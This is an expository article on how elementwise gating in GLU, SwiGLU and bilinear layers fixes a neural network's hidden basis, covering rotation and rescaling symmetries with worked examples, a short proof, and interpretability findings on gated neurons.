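# Why elementwise gating fixes the hidden basis of a neural network, and what bilinear layers show about it

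## Rotations, hidden channels and three meanings of a preferred basis

A neural network computes its output by passing a vector through a series of matrices, with a simple nonlinear operation between each matrix and the next. Training sets their entries. The vector between two matrices is a hidden layer, and each of its coordinates is a channel (many papers call it a neuron). A gated layer computes two vectors from the same input and multiplies them coordinate by coordinate. Most of today's open language models contain gated layers.

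Researchers who try to explain a network from its internals would like to treat its channels as its working parts. That makes sense only if the channels' coordinate axes are special, because a hidden vector is a point in a space and can be described using any axes. The choice of axes makes no difference to what some networks compute. It does matter in gated networks, though it is easy to conclude too much from this.

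### Turning the hidden vector

Suppose first that no operation is applied between the two matrices, so an input x gives the hidden vector h = Wx and the output y = Ph. Let R be a rotation, so RᵀR is the identity. We then replace W with RW and P with PRᵀ.

New hidden vector: (RW)x = Rh

New output: (PRᵀ)(RW)x = PWx = y

Every channel may now hold a different number, but the output is the same for every input. This is the network's rotational symmetry. The same is true for any invertible matrix M, not only rotations, as long as the next matrix absorbs M⁻¹. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words, and concludes that there is no reason to expect one coordinate of an embedding to differ from any other direction. The paper calls such a basis non-privileged. A privileged basis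 is a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions.

A basis usually becomes privileged through an activation function, which applies the same nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the hidden vectors (1, −1) and (1, −2) both into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vectors by 45 degrees, ReLU gives roughly (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0) instead. To recover the original output, the next matrix would have to send both of these to (1, 0). No matrix can do this, because the second vector is 1.5 times the first, and multiplying both by a matrix preserves that ratio.

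Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which invertible matrices can pass through each of several activation functions, meaning that applying the matrix before the activation is equivalent to applying some matrix after it. With no activation, every invertible matrix passes through. With ReLU, only reorderings of the channels combined with positive rescalings do, and with the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), only reorderings do. With powers such as z², all monomial matrices pass through, which are reorderings combined with a nonzero rescaling of each channel. They also tested the ReLU case on a small image classifier by transforming the features just before an activation, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the later layers for another 50 epochs. The classifier lost much less accuracy when the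 transformation was a reordering with positive rescaling than when it was a random rotation.

Some channel-by-channel operations don't have this effect. If a network always multiplies its first channel by 3 and its second by 0.5, it is multiplying by a diagonal matrix D, and PD is just another matrix. Such an operation is foldable, meaning that we can merge it exactly into a neighbouring matrix. The network is then linear again, and the hidden vector can be rotated as freely as before. A gate also multiplies each channel by a number, but that number changes with the input, so no fixed matrix can replace the gate.

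### Gated layers and bilinear layers

The elementwise product, written ⊙, multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, so that (2, 3) ⊙ (5, −1) = (10, −3). A gated linear unit, or GLU, is a layer of the form

GLU(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)),

where σ is an activation function. Wx is the linear branch, σ(Vx) the gate branch and P the readout. (Papers on language models often call W, V and P the up, gate and down projections.) The hidden vector is the product of the two branches, and its channels are the coordinates of that product. The members of the family differ only in σ:

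| Layer | σ(z) |
|---|---|
| GLU, original form | 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the sigmoid |
| SwiGLU | z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), also known as Swish or SiLU |
| GEGLU | z·Φ(z), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution |
| ReGLU | max(0, z), which is ReLU |
| Bilinear layer | z, in other words no activation function |

SwiGLU is P((Wx) ⊙ Swish(Vx)) and the bilinear layer is P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)). The bilinear layer has no activation but is still not a linear function of x, since doubling the input quadruples the output. If w and v are the rows of W and V for a given channel, the channel equals (wᵀx)(vᵀx), which *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) rewrites as xᵀ(wvᵀ)x. The channel is then a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, and the entries of wvᵀ are the weights. Swapping W and V leaves a bilinear layer unchanged but generally changes a gated layer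 with an activation on one branch, as *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) points out.

The name comes from Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), whose *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* used a sigmoid gate in a language model that computes its output at each position from a limited window of preceding words. They wanted a branch without an activation so that the training signal could pass through many layers without shrinking. They also tried the bilinear layer, which they credit to Mnih and Hinton (2007). *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) moved these layers into the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, where they replace the first matrix and the activation of each feed-forward block. A gated block has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of channels by a third, from 3,072 to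 2,048, to keep the parameter count the same.

Gating has since become the default. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as models that use SwiGLU, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) also includes Gemma among models with SwiGLU or GEGLU blocks. Exceptions include the Nemotron-3 architecture, which uses a squared ReLU without a gate and which *Training nGPT* (2026) adopts for its experiments.

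### Features

In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that a person can recognise and that the network seems to represent as a direction in its hidden space. A channel is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a channel in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has channels. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes another possible cause, which is that features at right angles to one another also mix in the channels if they do not lie along the axes. To look for features whether or not they lie along the axes, Bricken and colleagues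 trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that rewrites each hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For a layer with 512 channels, the dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 directions.

### Three claims about the axes

The claim that a gated layer has a preferred basis can mean three things. The weakest is *blocked rotation*, which means that the architecture does not in general let the neighbouring matrices undo a rotation of the hidden vector. A stronger claim, *determined channels*, is that anyone who knew a particular layer's output for every input could work out its channels, up to their order and scale. The claim most people care about is *interpretable channels*, which means that each channel corresponds to a feature.

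It follows from algebra that elementwise gating blocks rotations of the hidden basis, and recent work assumes this. Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, design training algorithms around the symmetries of each kind of weight matrix, and for SwiGLU blocks they use permutation of the channels. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* also includes rescalings, which gives the full set of monomial matrices. Rescaling is harmless because, for example, tripling one row of W and dividing the matching column of P by three leaves the output unchanged. Reordering and rescaling both preserve the set of axes because neither tilts an axis.

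Even when the hidden vector cannot be rotated, the function does not always determine the channels. A bilinear layer with two inputs, two channels and one output shows this. Let W and V both be the identity, and let the readout add the two channels.

Hidden vector: (x₁², x₂²)

Output: x₁² + x₂²

Now let W and V both be a rotation by 45 degrees, and leave the readout alone.

Hidden vector: ((x₁ + x₂)²/2, (x₁ − x₂)²/2)

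Output: x₁² + x₂²

The cross terms cancel, so the two layers compute the same function. A rotation by any other angle would also have worked, because the output is the squared length of x, which does not depend on the choice of axes. Infinitely many sets of channels therefore compute this function, so it does not have determined channels.

The second hidden vector is not a rotation of the first, because it contains the product x₁x₂, which no weighted sum of x₁² and x₂² can supply. The two layers agree only because this readout adds the channels with equal weight. If the network also needed x₁² on its own, no readout could get it from the second pair of channels. Blocked rotation therefore holds here, as it does in any bilinear layer. It means that no change of readout compensates for a rotation for all choices of the layer's weights, but a particular readout may still give the same output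 after a rotation.

The same pair of layers separates blocked rotation from interpretable channels. Say that x₁ is 1 when a text is in Korean and 0 otherwise, and that x₂ does the same for academic citations. In the first layer each channel responds to one of the two properties. In the second, a Korean text without citations gives ½ in both channels, and so does a citation in a text that is not Korean. Both channels are polysemantic, and the hidden vector does not even distinguish the two cases. The architecture is the same, and so is the function, which means that neither can be what makes the first layer readable. (The first layer also shows that channels can be interpretable without the function determining them.)

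Bricken and colleagues give a reason to doubt that training would produce the tidier of the two layers. They consider a single neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors a polysemantic neuron. The example is tiny, and they note that the advantage can vanish with a squared-error loss. But they also report that when they forced real models to keep only one neuron active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic.

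Blocked rotation is still relevant to interpretability. Elhage and colleagues describe a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, and some experiments support this idea. Earlier work on image networks had found single neurons easier to match with human concepts than random combinations of neurons. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the comparison on layers without an activation function, in a modified ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt model, and found that rotated axes matched concepts at least as well as the original ones. These networks have no GLU-style gated layers, so the result is evidence about privileged bases in general but doesn't show whether gating has the same effect.

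### The input of the layer can still turn

All three claims concern the hidden vector, which lies between the product and the readout. The layer's input can be rotated without changing the product. If an earlier part of the network delivers Rx instead of x, we can replace W by WRᵀ and V by VRᵀ. Then WRᵀRx = Wx and VRᵀRx = Vx, so both branches compute the same values as before. We can also rotate the output by replacing P with RP, provided that the next part of the network compensates.

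In a Transformer, the layer's input and output vectors belong to the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads its input from and adds its output to. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested whether this stream can be rotated without affecting the model's performance. They first replaced the normalisation step of a 200-million-parameter model with one that treats all directions alike. Then they multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its transpose. On average, the loss rose very slightly from a baseline of about 3.02, by much less than it varies between training runs with different random starting weights.

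"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" investigates why a few coordinates of the residual stream hold enormous values, which should not happen if all directions are equivalent. It rules out the normalisation step as the source and gives strong evidence against rounding error. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers performed no worse, and the outliers disappeared from the stream. When all layers shared one rotation, however, the outliers remained in the coordinates in which the layers compute. The main suspected cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each weight, but the paper leaves the question open. Training can apparently favour particular axes even when the architecture does not.

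## Why an elementwise product cannot be absorbed into the surrounding weights

Most Transformer layers multiply each coordinate of their input by a learned number called a gain. Gains can be absorbed into the layer's weights, so unlike gates, they don't prevent us from rotating the input vector.

### Gains merge into the next matrix

Transformer layers usually normalise their input first. RMSNorm, a common way to do this, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by its own gain. Let n be the vector after the division and γ the vector of gains. The next matrix, W, receives γ ⊙ n.

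This is an elementwise product, but γ no longer changes once training has ended. If diag(γ) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then

W(γ ⊙ n) = (W diag(γ)) n.

We can store W diag(γ) in place of W and delete the gains. For example, with gains of 2 and ½, the row (1, 4) of W becomes (2, 2). Both versions give 8 for n = (3, 1).

If several matrices multiply the same vector, the gains must be merged into each of them. A gated layer has two such matrices, W and V. LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation, also adds a fixed vector β after the gains. Multiplying by W turns β into Wβ, so the next layer needs a bias term to hold it. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* gives these rules and a case in which the merge fails. In some older Transformers, the normalised vector also travels along a skip connection, which bypasses the layer and has no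 weights to absorb the gains. Merging the gains into the layer's first matrix then changes the output.

Once the gains are gone, RMSNorm only divides the whole vector by one number. A rotation R preserves the length of a vector, so this number is the same for Rx as for x, and normalising Rx gives R times the normalised x. SliceGPT and QuaRot, two methods for making language models cheaper to run, use this fact to rotate the residual stream, according to the *Atlas*.

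Fixed factors on the hidden channels of a gated layer are equally harmless. For any fixed vector ℓ,

ℓ ⊙ (a ⊙ b) = (ℓ ⊙ a) ⊙ b,

so we can merge ℓ into the readout or into the matrix of the linear branch. A fine-tuning method called (IA)³ learns factors of this kind, one for each hidden channel. The *Atlas* shows that they always merge into the readout, and that in a SwiGLU layer they also merge into W. In an ungated layer with the GELU activation, the first matrix can take in only factors of 0 and 1.

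Sigaud, Masson and colleagues (2015) likewise observe in *Gated Networks*, a survey of networks that multiply signals together, that giving each channel of an elementwise product its own adjustable weight would not let the network compute anything new, because the matrices around the product can already produce the same effect. They write that the added weights might still make training more flexible.

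### A gate is a different matrix for each input

We can also write a gate as a diagonal matrix, diag(g(x)), where g(x) = σ(Vx) is the gate branch, but this matrix changes with x.

A single channel with linear branch x₁ and gate x₂ outputs x₁x₂. The output is 0 for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 1 for their sum, (1, 1). A fixed matrix can't reproduce this, because its output for the sum would have to be the sum of its outputs, 0 + 0 = 0. A fixed factor on the linear branch doesn't work either, because the inputs (1, 2) and (1, 3) both have a linear branch of 1, but the channel outputs 2 for the first and 3 for the second.

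So we can't delete the gate. It might still be possible to rotate the channels, if some other gated layer computed the rotated hidden vector. Suppose that we rotate the linear branch u and want the gated result to rotate with it. Since RᵀR is the identity,

R diag(g) u = (R diag(g) Rᵀ)(Ru).

The gate for the rotated branch Ru must therefore be the matrix R diag(g) Rᵀ. If R is a rotation by 45 degrees and the gate g is (3, 1), this matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its off-diagonal entries mix the two channels, which an elementwise gate cannot do because it only multiplies each channel by its own number. When g is (1, 3), the rows become (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The mixing thus changes with the input, so a neighbouring weight matrix, which is fixed, cannot absorb it as it can absorb a gain.

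### Rotating both branches by 45 degrees

That calculation left the gate elementwise and unrotated. The layer might still work if we rotated both branches, replacing W with RW and V with RV. Suppose the linear branch is a = (1, 2) and the gate branch is b = (3, 1). A 45-degree rotation sends (z₁, z₂) to (z₁ − z₂, z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Product before the rotation: (1, 2) ⊙ (3, 1) = (3, 2)

Rotated branches: about (−0.71, 2.12) and (1.41, 2.83)

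Product of the rotated branches: (−1, 6)

Original product, rotated: about (0.71, 3.54)

The rotation could pass through the product only if the last two vectors were equal, but their lengths are about 6.1 and 3.6.

This one pair of vectors doesn't rule out a readout that applies some other matrix C instead of undoing R, because many matrices send (3, 2) to (−1, 6). But for a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the product is (0, 0). After the rotation, the branches are about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and their product is (−½, ½). Every matrix sends the zero vector to the zero vector, so no C can turn (0, 0) into (−½, ½).

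Multiplying out the rotated product shows where the extra numbers come from:

First channel: (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)/2

Second channel: (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)/2

The original product contains only a₁b₁ and a₂b₂. The rotated product also contains the cross terms a₁b₂ and a₂b₁, which no later matrix can produce from the original product.

### Which matrices pass through the product

We can find every change of axes that does work in the same way, by choosing inputs whose product is zero, even if we allow a different matrix on each branch and a third one after the product.

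**Theorem.** Let A, B and C be invertible n × n matrices such that (Aa) ⊙ (Bb) = C(a ⊙ b) for all vectors a and b. Then A, B and C are monomial matrices with their nonzero entries in the same positions.

*Proof.* Let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and let Aᵢ, Bᵢ and Cᵢ be column i of each of the three matrices. Multiplying a matrix by eᵢ gives its column i. Now set a = eᵢ and b = eⱼ.

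- If i ≠ j, then eᵢ ⊙ eⱼ = 0, so Aᵢ ⊙ Bⱼ = 0. There is no position in which Aᵢ and Bⱼ are both nonzero.
- If i = j, then eᵢ ⊙ eᵢ = eᵢ, so Aᵢ ⊙ Bᵢ = Cᵢ. An invertible matrix has no zero column, so there is at least one position in which Aᵢ and Bᵢ are both nonzero. Choose one and call it p(i).

Different columns have different chosen positions. If p(i) = p(j) for some i ≠ j, then Aᵢ and Bⱼ would both be nonzero at that position, which we have just ruled out. There are n columns and n positions, so each position is chosen for exactly one column.

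Suppose that Aᵢ had a second nonzero entry, in a position other than p(i). That position is p(j) for some j ≠ i, and Bⱼ is nonzero there. Again Aᵢ and Bⱼ would both be nonzero in one position, which is impossible. So Aᵢ has exactly one nonzero entry, at p(i). The same argument with A and B exchanged shows that Bᵢ has exactly one, also at p(i). Since Cᵢ is the product of Aᵢ and Bᵢ, its only nonzero entry is there too. ∎

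In matrix form, the solutions are

A = ΠD₁, B = ΠD₂, C = ΠD₁D₂,

where Π is a permutation matrix, which reorders the channels, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices without zeros on the diagonal. Every choice of these three works. For example, let A send (a₁, a₂) to (2a₂, 3a₁) and let B send (b₁, b₂) to (5b₂, b₁). The product is (10a₂b₂, 3a₁b₁), which needs no cross terms.

To apply such a change to a bilinear layer, we replace W with ΠD₁W and V with ΠD₂V, and multiply the readout on the right by the inverse of ΠD₁D₂. *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* (2024) notes that the monomial matrices form a group. Composing two such changes, or undoing one, therefore gives another change of the same kind.

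The proof uses the invertibility of C only to ensure that C has no zero column, and it follows that A and B are invertible too. Without some such condition, there would be trivial solutions, such as B = C = 0. The theorem also lets a and b vary independently, but a real layer computes both from the same x, so a particular layer may have further symmetries.

Very few rotations are monomial. The columns of a rotation or reflection matrix have length 1, so if a column has only one nonzero entry, that entry is 1 or −1. The monomial rotations and reflections are therefore the signed permutations, which reorder the channels and flip some of their signs. With two channels there are eight: the rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and four reflections. Rotating our first pair of branches by 90 degrees gives (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), whose product is (2, 3), the original product with its channels swapped.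 The signs cancel because both branches changed sign in the same channel.

A rotation of 2,048 channels, the number in Shazeer's gated blocks, has about 2.1 million independent angles. None of these angles can vary gradually without breaking the layer, because the signed permutations are isolated from one another.

Godfrey and colleagues had already proved one case. Their result that only monomial matrices pass through the activation z² covers layers in which both branches get the same matrix, A = B. The link is the identity

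a ⊙ b = ¼((a + b)² − (a − b)²),

in which the squares are taken coordinate by coordinate. Any matrix that passes through squaring must therefore pass through the product as well, and setting a = b gives the converse. Their proof also starts with basis vectors, which determine the only possible matrix after the activation once we know the one before it. But for a general activation σ this isn't enough to show that the matrix is monomial, so they look at derivatives. If a matrix passes through σ, then the rate at which one new channel changes with one old channel cannot depend on any of the other old channels. For a nonlinear σ this is possible only if each row of the matrix has a single nonzero entry.

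### Reordering and rescaling in real networks

Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, uses the surviving symmetries to make model files smaller. Two sets of weights can compute the same function but be stored as different bytes, so one file may compress better than the other. For SwiGLU blocks, Koike-Akino reorders the rows of W and V in the same way, rescales the rows of W, and undoes both changes in the readout. V keeps its scale because its output goes through an activation. The scaling factors are powers of two, which a computer can normally multiply by without rounding.

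Koike-Akino tried eight random reorderings of a group of 32 neighbouring channels in a Qwen3 model. All eight preserved the function and reduced the compressed size by 18 to 92 bytes. A search over a whole small language model, SmolLM2-135M, also included exact changes to the attention layers. It saved 14,416 bytes, less than 0.01% of a compressed file of about 208.5 million bytes, with no difference in the sampled outputs. Edits that slightly changed the function saved up to 23.4% on a larger model.

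The small saving means that the exact changes found by the search made little difference to the compression program. There are still many equivalent sets of weights, since 32 channels alone can be put in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders.

Even reordering depends on our being free to change both branches. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) studies a gate that removes this freedom. It computes η(Fx) ⊙ x, where F is a fixed matrix and η acts on each coordinate separately. If F has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the two channels are

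η(x₁ + 2x₂)x₁ and η(3x₁ + 4x₂)x₂.

Swapping x₁ and x₂ in the input gives η(2x₁ + x₂)x₂ and η(4x₁ + 3x₂)x₁, which are new functions rather than the old channels in a new order. Reordering the rows and columns of F to match would fix this, but F is fixed. The paper proves that no reordering passes through such a gate if every reordering of F's rows and columns changes F, as it does when all its entries are different. If F also has no zero entries, no rescaling passes through either. An ordinary gated layer still allows reorderings because we can reorder W, V and the readout together.

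### Products that can be rotated

Multiplying two vectors doesn't always single out a set of axes. In the 45-degree example, the product was (3, 2) before the rotation and (−1, 6) after it, and both add up to 5. The cross terms have opposite signs in the two channels, so they disappear from the sum. The sum of the products is the dot product aᵀb, and for any rotation

(Ra)ᵀ(Rb) = aᵀRᵀRb = aᵀb.

Attention, the part of a Transformer that moves information between positions in a text, computes a query vector for one position and a key vector for another. Their dot product determines how strongly the first position draws on the second. Attention uses only this sum, not the separate products of the vectors' entries, so we can rotate all queries and keys together without changing the result. We can even multiply the queries by any invertible matrix M, as long as we multiply the keys by the transpose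 of M⁻¹.

Some position encodings reduce this freedom. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on the position in the text, so M must be compatible with those rotations. *A Categorical Atlas* shows that a rescaling of the queries can be moved to the keys only if it multiplies both coordinates of each pair by the same factor. In a numerical check with unequal factors, the best fit still left an error of 7.6%.

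We can also keep the freedom to rotate without adding everything up, if the layer multiplies every pair of coordinates. Sigaud and colleagues describe a general multiplicative layer that takes two input vectors and gives each output its own weight for every product of a coordinate of one and a coordinate of the other. Rotating the inputs changes these weights but not the form of the layer. But the layer is much larger than the gated form. With 1,000 coordinates in each input and in the output, it has a billion weights, while the gated form with 1,000 channels has three matrices of a million weights each.

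Sigaud and colleagues treat the elementwise product as a three-way array, or tensor, with ones where all three indices agree and zeros everywhere else. A rotation generally puts nonzero numbers where the zeros were. If we rotate two branches by 45 degrees, multiply them and rotate the result back, we get

((a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)/√2, (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)/√2).

The general layer can represent this by changing its weights, but an elementwise product has no weights for the pairs a₁b₂ and a₂b₁.

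A gate also commutes with rotations if it multiplies the whole vector by a single number s(x), because s(x)(Rh) = R(s(x)h) however s depends on the input. The division in RMSNorm works this way, and so do the weights in attention, which multiplies each position's value vector by a single weight and sums the results. Koike-Akino therefore counts an invertible change of the value vectors, undone in the matrix that follows, among the exact symmetries.

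Weiler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *3D Steerable CNNs*, chose gates of this kind because they needed rotating the input to rotate the vectors inside the network in the same way. Their networks process three-dimensional data such as protein structures, and apply ReLU only to features that consist of a single number. For each vector feature, the network computes one extra number that doesn't change under rotation, passes it through a sigmoid and multiplies the whole vector by the result. They also tried a function that shrinks a vector according to its length, and one that multiplies every pair of coordinates and keeps all the results. Both handle rotations correctly, but the gates worked better in practice.

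In one test, a gated network trained on eight kinds of Tetris blocks in a fixed orientation correctly classified 99% of blocks shown in random orientations, compared with 27% for an ordinary convolutional network. The gates alone don't explain this result, because the same network reached only 36% without a smoothing step that reduces errors from the grid.

There are thus four ways to scale a vector, and only one of them blocks rotations:

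| | One number for the whole vector | A separate number for each channel |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every input | Fixed constant: rotations pass through | Gain: merges into the next matrix |
| Changes with the input | RMSNorm's division or an attention weight: rotations pass through | Elementwise gate: only monomial matrices pass through |

There are intermediate cases, since a layer can also share each gate among a few channels. The networks of Weiler and colleagues do this, with one gate for all the coordinates of a vector feature. To see which changes of axes survive, leave the gates as they are and ask when a matrix M can move past them, so that M diag(g) = diag(g) M. Comparing the entries in row i and column j gives

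Mᵢⱼgⱼ = gᵢMᵢⱼ.

If the gates of channels i and j differ for even one input, Mᵢⱼ must be zero. M can therefore mix only channels that share a gate. If channels share gates in groups of three, we can still rotate the channels within each group. In a GLU every channel has its own gate, so each group has one member and M is diagonal. The reorderings don't appear in this calculation because they move the gates along with the channels.

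## SwiGLU and other gates that contain an activation function

A bilinear layer's only nonlinearity is the elementwise product, which is enough to restrict changes of axes to reorderings and rescalings of the channels. SwiGLU adds an activation function to one of the two branches, which rules out some of the rescalings and gives the branches different roles. It can't restrict the axes themselves any further, because the product already fixes them.

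### Which changes survive the activation function

One channel of a gated layer has a linear branch u = wᵀx and a gate input g = vᵀx, and its value is u·σ(g). The layer then multiplies this value by a column p of the readout.

We can reorder the channels whatever σ is, because every channel has the same activation function. We can also multiply w by any nonzero number c and divide p by c, because u lies outside the activation function. Multiplying v by c is harder. The readout can undo it only if there is a fixed nonzero number k with

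σ(cg) = kσ(g) for every g.

In a bilinear layer σ(g) = g, so k = c always works. With ReLU, it works for positive c but fails for negative c, because max(0, −g) is zero wherever max(0, g) is positive.

For Swish, suppose first that c is positive. When g is large, Swish(g) is close to g and Swish(cg) is close to cg, so k must equal c. Dividing both sides by cg leaves

1/(1 + e⁻ᶜᵍ) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ),

which holds for every g only if c = 1. If c is negative, Swish(cg) shrinks to zero as g grows while Swish(g) keeps growing, so no k works. The same argument covers GELU, with Φ in place of the sigmoid. For the sigmoid gate of the original GLU, setting g = 0 gives ½ = ½k, so k = 1 and again c = 1.

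The length of a SwiGLU channel's gate row v therefore affects what the layer computes. If we multiply v by a positive c and divide p by c, the gate becomes

Swish(cg)/c = g/(1 + e⁻ᶜᵍ).

For very small c this is close to g/2, so the channel is nearly bilinear, and for very large c it is close to ReLU. At g = −1, it equals about −0.48 for c = 0.1, −0.27 for c = 1 and −0.00005 for c = 10.

Swapping the two branches leaves the output unchanged only if the gate has no nonlinear activation function. Nathan Breslow shows in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* that the swap requires σ(a)b = σ(b)a for all a and b. Then σ(z)/z must be the same for every nonzero z, so σ must be linear. Swish doesn't meet this condition. For branch values of 2 and 1, Swish(2)·1 is about 1.76, but Swish(1)·2 is about 1.46.

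These are the changes that the readout can undo, or that need no undoing, whatever the layer's weights are:

| Layer | Reorder the channels | Factor on the linear branch | Factor on the gate branch | Swap the branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | Yes | Any nonzero number | Any nonzero number | Yes |
| ReGLU | Yes | Any nonzero number | Any positive number | No |
| SwiGLU, GEGLU, original GLU | Yes | Any nonzero number | Only 1 | No |

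A layer with 2,048 channels thus has 4,096 free scaling factors if it is bilinear and 2,048 if it is a SwiGLU layer.

### Checking that nothing else passes through

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* states that the symmetries of the hidden units in SwiGLU and GEGLU blocks form the full group of monomial matrices, which acts through the linear branch. The paper's preceding lemma covers only ungated layers, but a short argument confirms the claim for gated ones.

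Let a matrix A act on the linear branch, B on the input to the gate and an invertible C on the product, and suppose that

(Au) ⊙ σ(Bg) = C(u ⊙ σ(g)) for all vectors u and g,

where σ is not constant. Setting u = eⱼ and comparing channel i on both sides gives

Aᵢⱼ σ((Bg)ᵢ) = Cᵢⱼ σ(gⱼ).

Row i of C has at least one nonzero entry, say Cᵢⱼ. Then Aᵢⱼ is nonzero too, and σ((Bg)ᵢ) is a fixed multiple of σ(gⱼ). If the row had a second nonzero entry Cᵢₗ, then σ(gⱼ) would be a fixed multiple of σ(gₗ), which is impossible because gⱼ and gₗ vary independently. So each row of C has exactly one nonzero entry, and A has its nonzero entries in the same positions. The number (Bg)ᵢ can depend only on gⱼ, since otherwise we could change it freely while σ(gⱼ) stayed the same. So the only nonzero entry in row i of B is Bᵢⱼ, which must be one of the gate factors in the table.

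The *Atlas* is therefore right that a SwiGLU layer's hidden vector can be reordered and rescaled by any monomial matrix. But all of the rescaling has to happen in W, while V can only have its rows reordered.

The table lists changes that work for all weights, but particular weights can allow more. For example, Swish satisfies Swish(g) − Swish(−g) = g, so two SwiGLU channels with the same w but opposite v and opposite p add up to u·g times p, which is exactly one bilinear channel. We can therefore swap w and v in such a pair, although we can't in SwiGLU channels generally.

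### Other places for the activation function

The branches are asymmetric because of where the activation function sits. Breslow also considers a layer that applies σ after the product, so that each channel equals σ(u·g). Swapping the branches, or multiplying one by c and the other by 1/c, then changes nothing because u·g stays the same. But if σ is Swish, we can no longer rescale the linear branch on its own. Both designs leave one free scaling factor per channel, but in different places. Breslow presents this as a way of looking at gated layers and reports no experiments.

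The fixed gate η(Fx) ⊙ x from *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* removes even the reorderings. The paper calls it FiGLU, for fixed gated linear unit, and draws the entries of F at random.

The same paper tested whether this matters in practice by training pairs of networks from different random starting weights and averaging the weights of each pair. Averages of ordinary networks usually perform badly, partly because matching channels sit in different positions. On image and graph data, averages of FiGLU networks had a lower loss than averages of ordinary networks. Reordering the channels of ordinary networks to match before averaging worked better still, so FiGLU did not remove all of the mismatch between separately trained networks.

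### One SwiGLU channel in four cases

The gate in ReGLU acts as a switch that lets the linear branch through or blocks it, but the gate in SwiGLU does not, because Swish is slightly negative for negative inputs. The table gives the value of one channel for branches of size 2 and 1.

| Linear branch u | Gate input g | SwiGLU | ReGLU | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.46 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 1 | −1.46 | −2 | −2 |
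| 2 | −1 | −0.54 | 0 | −2 |
| −2 | −1 | 0.54 | 0 | 2 |

When g is positive, the channel has the sign of u. When g is negative, it has the opposite sign and is smaller. The exact relation is

Swish(−g) = −e⁻ᵍ Swish(g),

so at g = −1 the channel is 37% as large as at g = 1. With u = 2 and gate inputs of 5 and −5, the values are 9.93 and −0.07. The lowest value of Swish is about −0.28, near g = −1.28, which means that a negative gate input never passes on more than 28% of u.

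A strong positive value and a strong negative value of the same channel can have opposite effects on the model's output. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a channel of the language model OLMo-7B that affects the prediction of the word "when". Its gate input is positive if the residual stream does not already point towards "when". If the stream points towards words about time, the linear branch is negative, and the negative product makes "when" more likely. If the stream does not point towards such words, the product is positive and makes "when" less likely.

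The small negative values of Swish can matter too. In the last layer of the same model, Gerstner and Schütze found a channel that makes "again" more likely when its value is negative. After the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate input is slightly negative and the linear branch is positive, so their product is negative and supports "again". A ReLU gate would make the product zero. This is a single channel, but it contradicts the common assumption that Swish and GELU behave essentially like ReLU.

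For large positive g, Swish(g) is close to g, so the channel is close to the bilinear product u·g. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026) measured how much small language models use this region. In a SwiGLU model with 30 million parameters, the gate input exceeded 0.88 in 5% of cases, but these cases contributed 55% of the total squared size of the gated products.

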